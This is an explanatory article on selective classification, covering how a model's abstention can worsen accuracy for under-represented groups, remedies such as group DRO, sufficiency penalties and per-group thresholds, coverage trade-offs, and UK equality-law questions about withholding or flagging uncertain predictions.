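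The setting in "Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" leads directly to Proposition 4. For a two-class linear model with softmax response, the margin is half the model's raw score, with the sign reversed if the true label is the negative class. If the features are Gaussian with the same spread in every group, the margins are too. Suppose the genuine evidence adds 1 to the mean margin, while the shortcut adds 0.5 when it helps and subtracts 0.5 when it misleads. This gives the means in the running example, 1.5 and 0.5. If the shortcut's contribution grows to 1.25 and the spread stays at 1, the mean for the misled group drops to −0.25, and abstaining lowers that group's accuracy from 40% to 32%. So when a model relies more heavily on one shortcut, abstaining can reduce a group's accuracy instead of slowly improving it.

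Deep networks learn their own features, so their margins need not follow this pattern. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies how margins change during training in a simplified model with a genuine and a spurious signal. Margin growth always slows for majority examples. For a minority example, it speeds up if the spurious signal's contribution outweighs the genuine one's, and otherwise slows less than for a majority example with the same signal strengths. The two groups' margins therefore change differently during training, but this result doesn't give the shape of either group's margin distribution on new inputs, which the propositions depend on.

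*Unequal Uncertainty* instead attributes the harm to uncertainty that clusters in under-represented groups. This explains low coverage well, and Sahoo and colleagues prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is independent of group. But it doesn't explain falling accuracy, which occurs when too many of the errors are confident ones. If a model were unsure mainly when it was wrong about a minority, abstaining would remove those errors and the group's accuracy would rise.

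### Calibration and ranking

*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Bu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the shape of the margins. A two-class model is calibrated within a group if its probabilities match the actual frequencies in that group. For example, 80% of the group's inputs that are assigned an 80% probability of disease have the disease. The paper proves that if a model is calibrated within every group, each group's accuracy starts above 50% and improves as the threshold rises. If a group's accuracy falls, the model must therefore be miscalibrated for that group, even if it is well calibrated on average.

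Calibration within groups doesn't make their curves equal, because one group may have many more clear-cut cases than another. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the guarantee to models that predict a number, for which there is no 50% point. The guarantee requires that group membership give no further information about the outcome once the model's learned features are known. If the model predicts the average outcome for those features and uses the outcome's variance given those features as its measure of uncertainty, every group's mean squared error falls as coverage falls.

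Rabanser and Papernot look at the problem as one of ranking. They bound the gap between selective accuracy and its upper limit by a sum of three terms:

- Bayes noise, which comes from inputs whose label is uncertain even with perfect knowledge.
- Approximation error, which comes from a model that differs from the best possible classifier.
- Ranking error, which is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong set of inputs.

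Finite test data adds a fourth term, and imperfect optimisation and changes in the data together add a fifth. If the input fully determines the label, the gap equals the ranking term, so a group whose accuracy falls as the model abstains more has a severe ranking error.

The bound applies to the whole population, and the average error can be small even when the error for one group is large. In the invented example of a hospital with 900 majority and 100 minority patients, the gap after abstention was about 5 points overall but 75 points for the minority.

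Monotone recalibration would not stop a group's accuracy from falling. It keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, so, like rescaling softmax response, it leaves the accuracy-coverage curve unchanged. Recalibrating each group separately would not help either, because the order within each group, and therefore the shape of its curve, would stay the same. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, made confidence values more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged.

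A better ranking may need information that the confidence score leaves out. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) tests whether a second model can predict the first model's errors better than the first model's own probabilities do. On credit default and bank marketing data, the second model's advantage was larger in subgroups where the first was worse calibrated, and almost zero when the first was well calibrated overall. Confident mistakes in a group where the first model does poorly may therefore follow a pattern that another model can learn, although the experiments did not test whether using that pattern would make abstention fairer.

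## Can abstention be made to help every group?

The most direct remedy is to make a model about equally accurate for every group before letting it abstain. Jones and colleagues tried this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, and it largely worked on their five datasets. Later researchers have tried other methods, which differ in what they guarantee and what information about the groups they require.

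### Training for the worst group

Proposition 3 implies that a worst group with a much higher starting error will struggle to match the group-agnostic reference. Jones and colleagues therefore retrained their models with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a method from Sagawa and colleagues. It chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average training loss in group *g*. If a minority makes up 10% of the data, standard training will accept a rise of 0.1 in the minority's loss in exchange for a fall of 0.02 in the majority's, because 0.9 × 0.02 is more than 0.1 × 0.1. Under group DRO, the same exchange makes the objective worse whenever the minority has the higher loss. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss after each batch of examples, and updates the model on the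 weighted loss.

The group DRO models had much smaller accuracy gaps at full coverage. As coverage fell, worst-group accuracy rose consistently, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, although small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The worst group's margin distribution also came to resemble the average one. The group DRO objective doesn't guarantee this result, which was observed on these five datasets, because two groups can have the same average loss but differently shaped margin distributions.

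There were a few exceptions. Accuracy dropped in two MultiNLI groups at about 20% average coverage, when the model was answering fewer than 1% of the examples in those groups. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from these groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 were mislabeled, so much of the drop came from errors in the dataset. Two CivilComments groups improved only slowly, but their curves looked more like those of the other groups once the researchers removed comments on which the human raters were closely split.

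On Waterbirds, the group DRO model had a learning rate 100 times lower and a penalty on large weights 10,000 times higher than the standard-training model, so the change in margins may not be due entirely to the objective. The CivilComments comparison is better because the two models differed only in the objective and the number of training passes over the data.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Choosing the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy also requires group labels in the validation data. The finished model can be used without group labels.

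### A toxicity study in which group DRO failed

Surana reports the opposite result on comments from the collection that CivilComments draws on. The study used 200,000 comments, 8% of them toxic, and trained a small language model in several ways, including standard training and group DRO. Abstention cut overall error sharply with standard training, but with group DRO the error rate on the remaining comments rose as the model abstained more.

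Surana blames poor calibration. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points with standard training and 13.4 with group DRO. But a badly calibrated model can still rank its answers well, and the group DRO model separated toxic from non-toxic comments almost as well as the standard model (AUC of 0.928 against 0.940).

A more specific explanation is that group DRO raised the predicted probability of toxicity. Suppose a model gives one harmless comment a 5% probability of being toxic and another 80%. It is 95% confident in its right answer and 80% confident in its wrong one, so it would abstain on the wrong answer first. If training adds 1.5 to the log-odds of both, the probabilities become 19% and 95%. The model is now 81% confident in the right answer and 95% confident in the wrong one, so it would abstain on the right answer first. Consistent with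 this, Surana found that group DRO raised the toxicity scores of 68% to 76% of the harmless comments examined that mentioned an identity. Surana also tried temperature scaling, but it can't change the order in which the model abstains.

The two studies disagree about whether average accuracy improves when a group DRO model abstains on this kind of data. They don't conflict on the more important claim, that abstention helps every group once accuracy is similar across groups, because Surana's model never reached similar accuracy across groups. The error gap between comments mentioning white people and comments mentioning no identity was 19.9 points with standard training and 20.5 with group DRO. Comments mentioning no identity made up 91% of the test data and still had 83% of the group weight during training, which Surana lists as a limitation. The test set also had only 83 comments mentioning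 Jewish people and 129 mentioning gay or lesbian people. Surana's study is better evidence that group DRO can fail to close the gaps than that closing them doesn't help.

Surana found that abstention helped least on some of the comments that mentioned an identity, with all three training methods. With standard training, error on comments mentioning no identity was close to zero at half coverage. Error on comments mentioning white people was at least 14% at every coverage, whichever method was used. The models made many of their mistakes with high confidence. For example, the standard model gave a harmless comment condemning the neo-Nazis in Charlottesville an 88% probability of being toxic, and the group DRO model gave it 99%.

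### Making the same score mean the same thing

Bu and colleagues responded to the 2021 paper within months. Their remedy is meant to achieve sufficiency, which means that group membership adds no information about the label once the model's learned features are known.

A model can be trained to learn features that capture everything group membership reveals about the label. The method trains a separate small predictor for each group on the shared features. For each training example, it compares how well the predictor for the example's own group and the predictor for a randomly drawn group fit the true label. If the own-group predictor does better, group membership still carries information about the label that the features miss, and the training objective adds a penalty proportional to the difference. The method needs group labels during training but not afterward.

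Exactly sufficient features make it possible to calibrate a score within every group, and the guarantee that abstention never hurts a group then covers precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) as well as accuracy. The penalty only brings a real model closer to this condition. Bu and colleagues measured the remaining disparity as the area between two groups' precision curves across all coverages, where zero means no gap:

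| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Sufficiency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

The penalty gave the smallest gap every time, while group DRO made the gap on the X-rays wider than standard training did. The penalty's clearest drawback was on Adult, where it lowered the area under the overall accuracy curve from 0.931 to 0.887. On the other three datasets, that area was larger than with standard training.

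However, Bu and colleagues' guarantee covers groups defined by an attribute alone, such as all patients without a device, whereas Jones and colleagues define groups by both the attribute and the label. Everyone in the group "effusion, no device" has an effusion, so a model calibrated within that group would have to give every member a 100% probability of effusion.

The difference matters for the patients who motivated the original paper. Suppose 1,000 patients have no drain. The model gives 900 of them a 5% chance of effusion, and 45 of those have an effusion. It gives the other 100 a 60% chance, and 60 of those have one. The model is perfectly calibrated for patients without a drain. If it now abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, accuracy for these patients rises from 91.5% to 95%. But accuracy for those with an untreated effusion falls from 57% (60 of 105) to zero, because the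 model still answers only for the 45 it misses. The 60 it had detected go to a doctor instead, so whether they lose anything depends on what the doctor does.

### Overlapping groups

People belong to many groups at once, and a model can treat women and older patients well on average but older women badly. Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (2025), give a method for any chosen collection of groups, including overlapping ones. It starts from a model that predicts probabilities and has two properties:

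- It is calibrated over the whole population.
- It is multiaccurate, meaning that its average prediction is close to the true average in every group, and also in the part of each group picked out by any rule from a chosen class of simple rules.

The model then answers only when its probability is at most ε or at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. It answers at most a fraction ε of all inputs incorrectly. Within each group, it abstains hardly more often than the best possible selective classifier built for that group from the simple rules.

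Suppose a simple rule is always right when it predicts disease in older women. Multiaccuracy then requires the model's average predicted probability of disease for the women the rule identifies to be close to 100%, so the model must make predictions for most of them instead of abstaining. Training requires group labels, but the final abstention threshold is the same for everyone.

The guarantee is weak for small groups, because the tolerance is a share of the whole population. If ε is 1%, the model could be wrong about up to 10% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and about everyone in a group that makes up a hundredth. The standard for abstention can also be easy to meet. The competing classifiers must make no errors, so if no simple rule is reliable for a group, the best of them may abstain on everyone in it, and the model may do the same. The paper's experiments use only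 synthetic data, so we can't tell from them how often this would happen in a hospital.

### A separate error limit for each group

Salem and colleagues leave the model unchanged and set a separate confidence threshold for each group. Their method arranges multiple-choice questions in a tree of groups, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and difficulty levels within each subject at the bottom. For each group, it uses labelled examples to find the loosest threshold at which the error rate is very likely to be within a chosen limit. For a new question, the method first tries the threshold for the most specific group. If that group has no valid threshold, or the model's confidence doesn't meet it, the method tries the next broader group. The model abstains if its confidence meets none of the thresholds.

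The method makes each test stricter as the number of groups grows, so that all the limits are likely to hold at once. This makes small groups hard to certify. With an error limit of 10% and a 2% chance of wrongly passing a group, even a group with no errors needs at least 38 answered examples to pass.

The formal guarantee applies to a version that uses separate data for each level of the tree. Salem and colleagues ran a version that reuses the data, which lets the model answer more questions but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also limits error only across all the questions that a given threshold handles. If a small group has no threshold of its own, the model may answer that group's questions using a broader group's threshold, and the error limit may then not hold for the small group alone.

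On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the three models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of these two models abstained on every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group. The method needs no retraining, but it requires group labels for each question, both when setting thresholds and when answering.

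### Who gets fewer answers?

Jones and colleagues studied only accuracy, leaving open what harm abstaining does and whether it is fair for groups to have different coverage. Holding every group to the same error limit can make coverage very unequal. For example, a model might serve two groups of 1,000 patients. In both, it is right on 98% of clear cases and 80% of hard ones, but group A has mostly clear cases and group B mostly hard ones. The model must keep the error rate among its answers at 5% or less in each group, and it answers as many cases as it can within that limit.

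| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear / hard cases | 800 / 200 | 200 / 800 |
| Answered | 960 | 240 |
| Wrong answers | 48 | 12 |
| Referred to a doctor | 40 | 760 |
| All errors, if the doctor is right on 90% of referrals | 52 | 88 |
| All errors, if the doctor is right on 70% of referrals | 60 | 240 |
| All errors, if the model never abstains | 56 | 164 |

Both groups have an error rate of 5%, but coverage is 96% in group A and 24% in group B. If the model answered 600 patients in each group, taking the clear cases first, coverage would be equal, but the error rate would be 2% in group A and 14% in group B. No choice of thresholds closes both the coverage gap and the error gap here unless the model withholds answers it could safely give to group A. The same trade-off applies to a confidence score that evens out coverage, like the one in the 2026 audit of vision-language models,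 when one group has more hard cases.

Whether abstention leaves group B worse off depends on the doctor's accuracy. If the doctor is right on 90% of referrals, abstention cuts group B's errors from 164 to 88. If the doctor is right on only 70%, perhaps because 760 referrals are too many to read carefully, errors rise to 240. Selective accuracy and coverage are the same in both cases.

One way to account for the harm of referral is to penalize abstention. In the simplest case, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and α for an abstention, so the model should abstain when the chance of error is above α. Casacuberta and Kanade also let the abstention penalty depend on the true label. For example, if the penalty is 0.3 for a patient who has the disease and 0.1 for one who doesn't, the model should abstain when the probability of disease is between 12.5% and 75%. By the same logic, if referral means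 a long wait for one group and a short one for another, a single threshold refers the first group too often.

A model can also abstain on members of small groups just because it has little data about them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes choosing predictions for such cases that are consistent with the broader groups they belong to. It reserves abstention for cases where the evidence rules out every fair deterministic prediction. This gives small groups more answers, but it works only to the extent that they resemble the broader groups. The model's errors on patients with an untreated effusion came from patterns it had learned from the broader group.

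### Withholding or flagging: the position in UK law

Unequal coverage can also be a legal problem. *Unequal Uncertainty* examines two ways of handling uncertain predictions under the UK's Equality Act 2010, using consumer credit and reoffending risk as case studies. In selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and a person decides without it. In what the paper calls selective friction, the person sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

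The paper considers direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, an unlikely basis for a claim. A model's uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination is more plausible, and involves three steps:

1. The organisation applies a neutral rule to everyone. An uncertainty threshold is such a rule.
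2. The rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. In lending, applicants from under-represented groups may go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get.
3. The organisation can't justify the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the organisation would need evidence that abstention achieves it and that no less discriminatory alternative would do.

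Flagging is one such alternative, and the paper's case for it depends on this third step. A flag is easier to defend as proportionate because it keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the prediction. The paper also lists setting different thresholds for different groups. That could create a new problem if the groups are defined by race or sex, since the rule would then treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, and the Act allows almost no justification for direct discrimination.

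The paper acknowledges that the legal argument doesn't show that flags lead to better decisions. A loan officer may ignore the flag and follow the model, or may treat the flag as a reason to reject an applicant whom the model had tentatively rated low risk. The paper cites research in which most human overrides of algorithms were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups. In lending and sentencing, the person can't predict the outcome any better than the model can, whereas a doctor with an unclear X-ray can order another scan.

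Flags also don't catch the confident errors that the 2021 paper focuses on. When a model confidently misses an untreated effusion, the doctor sees its prediction without a flag, just as the prediction would pass the threshold in a system that abstains.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality when they buy and use such systems. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased. *Unequal Uncertainty* concludes that a public body would probably fall short if it adopted a prediction tool without asking the supplier how well calibrated the tool is within each group.
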